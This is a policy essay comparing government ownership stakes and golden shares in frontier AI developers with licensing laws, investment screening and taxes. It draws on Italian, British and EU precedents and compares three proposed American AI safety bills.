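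Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that a stake created by Congress would be more open and accountable than deals made by a president, and would come with rules on conflicts of interest. They point out that public pension funds such as CalPERS, which invests for California's public employees, already own large amounts of stock. Avi-Yonah doubts this comparison because a government, unlike a pension fund, has to face voters.

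S. 4825 does less for openness than its supporters might hope. The commission would have to publish its votes at shareholder meetings, but boards decide on releases. The bill does require an annual report on the positions taken by each commissioner who serves on a developer's board. However, another clause bars anyone on such a board from being a commissioner, so the report would have nobody to cover. Congress could fix this by requiring reports from the public's directors instead.

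A golden share could be safer because the government couldn't use it to order a developer to do anything. But officials could threaten to block a model unless the company changed the model's answers to political questions. Published tests, written reasons for any block and a quick appeal to a judge would make that threat harder to carry out. Those protections would matter even more if the president held the share personally, as Trump does at US Steel.

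## Could a law binding every developer do the same without shares?

Published tests, written reasons and appeals to a judge are ordinary parts of a licensing law, and Congress could write one without taking any shares. The case for calling compulsory stakes redundant runs as follows:

1. A legislature that can make every domestic developer hand over shares can also make every one of them obey a safety rule.
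2. A rule applies to a company because of what it does, whoever owns it.
3. So a rule can cover every developer that a compulsory stake could cover.
4. A rule can also give the government whatever power it wanted from the shares.
5. The shares therefore add nothing.

Regulating a company is legally easier than taking half of it, because the government rarely owes compensation for an ordinary safety rule. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on safety plans, transparency and incident reports, according to AEI's think-tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

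The argument is weaker against a negotiated stake, which a president might get from a willing company while Congress is deadlocked. But the executive branch has also restrained developers without owning them. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 said it did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models, and ten days later the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these controls and other steps amount to licensing in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

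A law can cover companies in which the government can't take a stake. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, including American companies in which no European government owns a share. An American law could also cover Mistral's or DeepSeek's sales in the United States. Neither rules nor stakes would do much to control a foreign laboratory that publishes its models' weights and does no business in the country. A law that defined "developer" poorly would also miss some domestic companies, whether it took shares or set rules.

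The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. Supporters of public stakes can reply that owners have access to a company's internal information, can act in cases that lawmakers did not foresee, and receive income.

### Do owners see more than inspectors?

In September 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. Lower Saxony, a part-owner, had two seats on the company's supervisory board, but the evidence came from researchers at West Virginia University, who had driven the cars with measuring equipment on board and found far more pollution than in the laboratory.

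An inspector can have better access than a director. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission owns no shares in nuclear plants, but it has kept its own inspectors at them since the late 1970s, and they can enter almost any part of a plant without warning.

Nobody has that kind of legal access to American AI developers. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the models could do. They asked for mandatory independent audits, because companies decide what voluntary audits can examine.

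Regulators with access to a company's information may still fail to act on it, though. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it. They had seen many of the problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them in time. A public director with the same information might have done better, but only with enough support on the board to change the bank's plans.

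### Cases that no rule foresaw

The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that ownership matters because no contract can cover every situation, and the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. Rules can't cover every situation either, and the owner decides what they leave open too. Suppose testers at Oak find that a new model persuades lonely users to give away their savings, but the government's published test covers only weapons and hacking. A licensing agency might have no ground for refusing the model, but Oak's board could hold it back for any reason.

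This is the best reply, but it supports only a stake large enough to control the board. A golden share has the same weakness that a rule has, because it also covers only the decisions that somebody listed in advance.

Hart developed the idea with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny in a 1997 article on when governments should run services themselves. They found the case for public ownership strongest when a private owner can save money by cutting quality in ways a contract can't catch, and weakest when innovation is very important. Both conditions apply to AI. A developer can give its safety team less time or worse staff, and no inspector's checklist would show it, but few industries depend more on innovation. So the theory doesn't settle the question, and people who disagree about public ownership may be disagreeing about how much innovation they are willing to lose.

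Congress could also give an agency broad discretion, such as the power to refuse any model that poses an unreasonable danger to the public. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so Congress would have to grant that discretion explicitly. An agency with enough discretion to handle every surprise could also abuse it much as a controlling owner could.

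### Collecting the money as a tax

The five imaginary developers together take in $300 billion a year. A 3 percent tax on those sales would raise $9 billion, or about $26 per American, if sales didn't fall. The government would collect the money in cash every year, and a company couldn't avoid the tax by declining to join a voluntary scheme. France has taxed the digital revenue of large technology companies at 3 percent since 2019, and most of the companies that pay are foreign. A similar American tax could cover DeepSeek's sales in the United States, which government stakes in American developers would not.

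Shares still have an advantage over a tax on profits, because the government can take them before a company makes a profit. They are also harder to avoid. Companies can move profits to subsidiaries in low-tax countries, but a shareholder in the parent company still owns part of those subsidiaries.

A government doesn't need shareholder votes to earn income from AI. It could hold non-voting shares, or buy ordinary shares on the stock market as Norway's sovereign wealth fund does, and leave safety to a regulator.

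### Italy's move from companies to sectors

Europe has tried replacing special shares and similar rights with laws. Until 2012 the Italian government had special powers over a few companies it had privatised, including Eni (oil), Enel (electricity) and Telecom Italia. The EU's top court ruled against Italy over these powers in 2000 and 2009, as it did in most golden share cases.

In March 2012 Mario Monti's government replaced Italy's golden shares with golden powers, which let the state block or set conditions on decisions across a whole sector. The powers first covered defence, national security, energy, transport and communications. Later governments added 5G networks in 2019 and finance, health, food and technologies including AI in 2020. A company notifies the government of a covered deal or decision and normally waits up to 45 days. If the government does nothing, the company can go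 ahead.

Companies sent 83 notifications in 2019 and 608 in 2022. Part of the increase came from the law's wider scope, and part probably came from lawyers who would rather notify a harmless deal than risk a large fine. The government let the great majority of the deals through without conditions.

Two cases show how far these powers reach into companies in which the government owns no shares. In 2020 the government stopped the telecoms company Fastweb from buying Huawei equipment for the core of its 5G network. In 2023 it limited the influence of the Chinese state-owned company Sinochem, the largest shareholder in the tyre maker Pirelli, partly by reserving the choice of Pirelli's chief executive for an Italian shareholder.

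### Investment screening in Britain and the EU

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, covers 17 sensitive fields. Anyone who wants to acquire more than 25 percent of a company in one of them, including a British buyer, must notify the government and wait for approval. Officials have 30 working days for an initial review and can then take another 30, plus 45 more in difficult cases. A purchase made without the required approval is void. In other fields, the government can review a deal for up to five years afterwards.

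AI is one of the 17 fields, but the original definition covered only AI used for identifying people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cybersecurity. A company that trained a general chatbot might have fallen outside it.

The government received 1,143 notifications in the year to March 2025 and issued 17 final orders, most of which set conditions. The first deal it blocked, in 2022, would have licensed camera technology from the University of Manchester to a Chinese company. Ministers could stop it because the Act covers assets such as intellectual property as well as company takeovers. A golden share in a company would not have let them block that deal.

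The EU's 2019 screening regulation made governments share information about foreign investments but left each country to decide whether to screen them. National authorities handled about 1,800 cases in 2023. Of those they formally reviewed, they approved 85 percent without conditions and 10 percent with conditions, and blocked 1 percent. In December 2025 negotiators agreed on a new regulation that would require every member state to screen foreign investments in certain fields, including AI, after an 18-month transition.

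These figures show that a government can watch a whole sector without owning any of it. But most screening concerns who buys a company. A British minister who approves the sale of an AI laboratory gets no say over the laboratory's next model unless the approval includes a condition covering that model.

### UniCredit and the limits of golden powers

In November 2024 the Italian bank UniCredit offered about €10 billion for a smaller Italian competitor, Banco BPM. The government approved the deal in April 2025 but told UniCredit to stop most of its business in Russia within nine months. It also set conditions on lending in Italy and on the investments of a fund manager that BPM owned. In July an Italian court struck down some of the conditions and upheld the one on Russia. UniCredit withdrew its offer ten days later and blamed the uncertainty over the golden power.

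The European Commission, which had cleared the merger under competition law, objected to the government's order in July. It said the order might break EU rules on mergers and the movement of capital. In November 2025 it began formal proceedings over the Italian law itself, arguing that the law let the government interfere unduly in bank mergers and in the European Central Bank's supervision.

Italy's government said it was protecting national security. That is plausible for the rule about the Russian business, but less so for the rule on how much one Italian bank lends after buying another. A government may be tempted to use a security power for other ends whether the power comes from a golden share or a law. An American licensing law for AI would therefore need the same limits on officials' discretion that a golden share would need.

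### Three American bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after a discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text still to come (Targeted News Service). Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy.

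The table uses the July version of the FRONTIER Act for thresholds and deadlines.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers it reaches | Any that has trained, or begun training, a model above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties for large ones | Developers of advanced models | Developers of frontier models |
| Who checks the models | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
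| What the government could stop | Development, release or internal use that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Any release without approval | Unacceptably dangerous releases; growth in capabilities beyond set limits |
| How fast | Emergency orders on a preliminary finding; safety plans due a year after the law passes | The model waits for approval | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

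Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three and the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have.

Senator Sanders's S. 4825 would not cover a laboratory with nothing to sell, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would, once the laboratory had begun training a big enough model. The government could then stop the laboratory from using the model, even internally. Only developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need full safety plans and yearly audits. Officials could raise the act's compute threshold but not lower it, so some dangerous models would fall outside the law as training methods became more efficient.

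**Emergency powers.** In the earlier example, all five developers have models that help people break into computer networks. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, so the commerce secretary could hold each model back for about four and a half months before needing a new finding. But the secretary would have to find a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A flaw likely to cause a hundred thefts of $20 million each wouldn't qualify, though a developer's own board could still delay the model because of it.

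Under the bill, information doesn't count as dangerous if people can already find it, but only if they can find it somewhere other than in an AI model. Ash therefore couldn't defend its release by pointing out that Cedar's model gives the same help.

**Penalties.** Oak's new model would bring in $1 billion a month, or about $33 million a day. The fine for breaking an emergency order is at most $10 million per violation per day, so a developer with a single violation might earn more by ignoring the order than by obeying it. Wilful violations are also a crime, which would probably deter executives more than the fine. The fine for most other breaches is at most $1 million a day, about 3 percent of the new model's daily revenue.

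Under the July bill, the largest developers would have to give a licensed verifier access to unredacted records at any time. The verifier would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories. But government testing would need a well-staffed agency, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July bill sets up its regulator in one line of the definitions. The commerce secretary would appoint that regulator, who would therefore be hardly more independent of the president than Sanders's commission.

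**Pace.** The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the federal testing body, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". A common slowdown was the strongest reason for the government to want a stake in every developer, but S. 4825 would probably forbid it to use its shares to impose one. Companies obeying a legal limit also wouldn't need to agree with their competitors to slow down, so they would face much less antitrust risk.

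The 18-month wait is the draft's main weakness. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most of its measures would start in September 2028. The emergency power would cover the gap only for serious and immediate dangers, judging by Jacobs's description in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). S. 4825 would take shares sooner, after 90 days, but its directors would first have to win elections at each company.

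### What a stake could add to a rule

A stake in one or two developers becomes more useful once a law binds them all. The law sets a minimum, so Ash no longer loses customers by meeting it. Public directors at Ash could then try something stricter, such as having a second team test every model, and publish the cost and results. If it worked, the regulator could require it of Cedar, Elm and Oak too. Regulators often depend on companies to estimate what a rule would cost, and the companies have a reason to exaggerate. A partly public developer could supply better figures, and the government wouldn't need shares in its competitors.

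Ownership also helps when a company runs out of money. In April 2025, the Chinese owner of British Steel was preparing to shut the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. Parliament passed a law in one day that let ministers order the company to keep them running. The law made the company act, which a veto rarely does. But taxpayers then had to cover hundreds of millions of pounds in costs at a business the government didn't own.

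A failing AI developer could create a similar problem. It might lose the engineers who protect its model weights from theft, and fines have little effect on a company that can't pay its debts. A regulator could order it to keep the weights safe, but somebody would have to pay for the work. If the public paid, the government could reasonably take shares, which would be cheap, in return.

Congress would have to coordinate a golden share law with any law binding every developer. The July version of the FRONTIER Act makes emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the government also held a golden share with a veto over dangerous releases, a developer could argue that the Act barred officials from using the veto against imminent catastrophic risks, where it would matter most.
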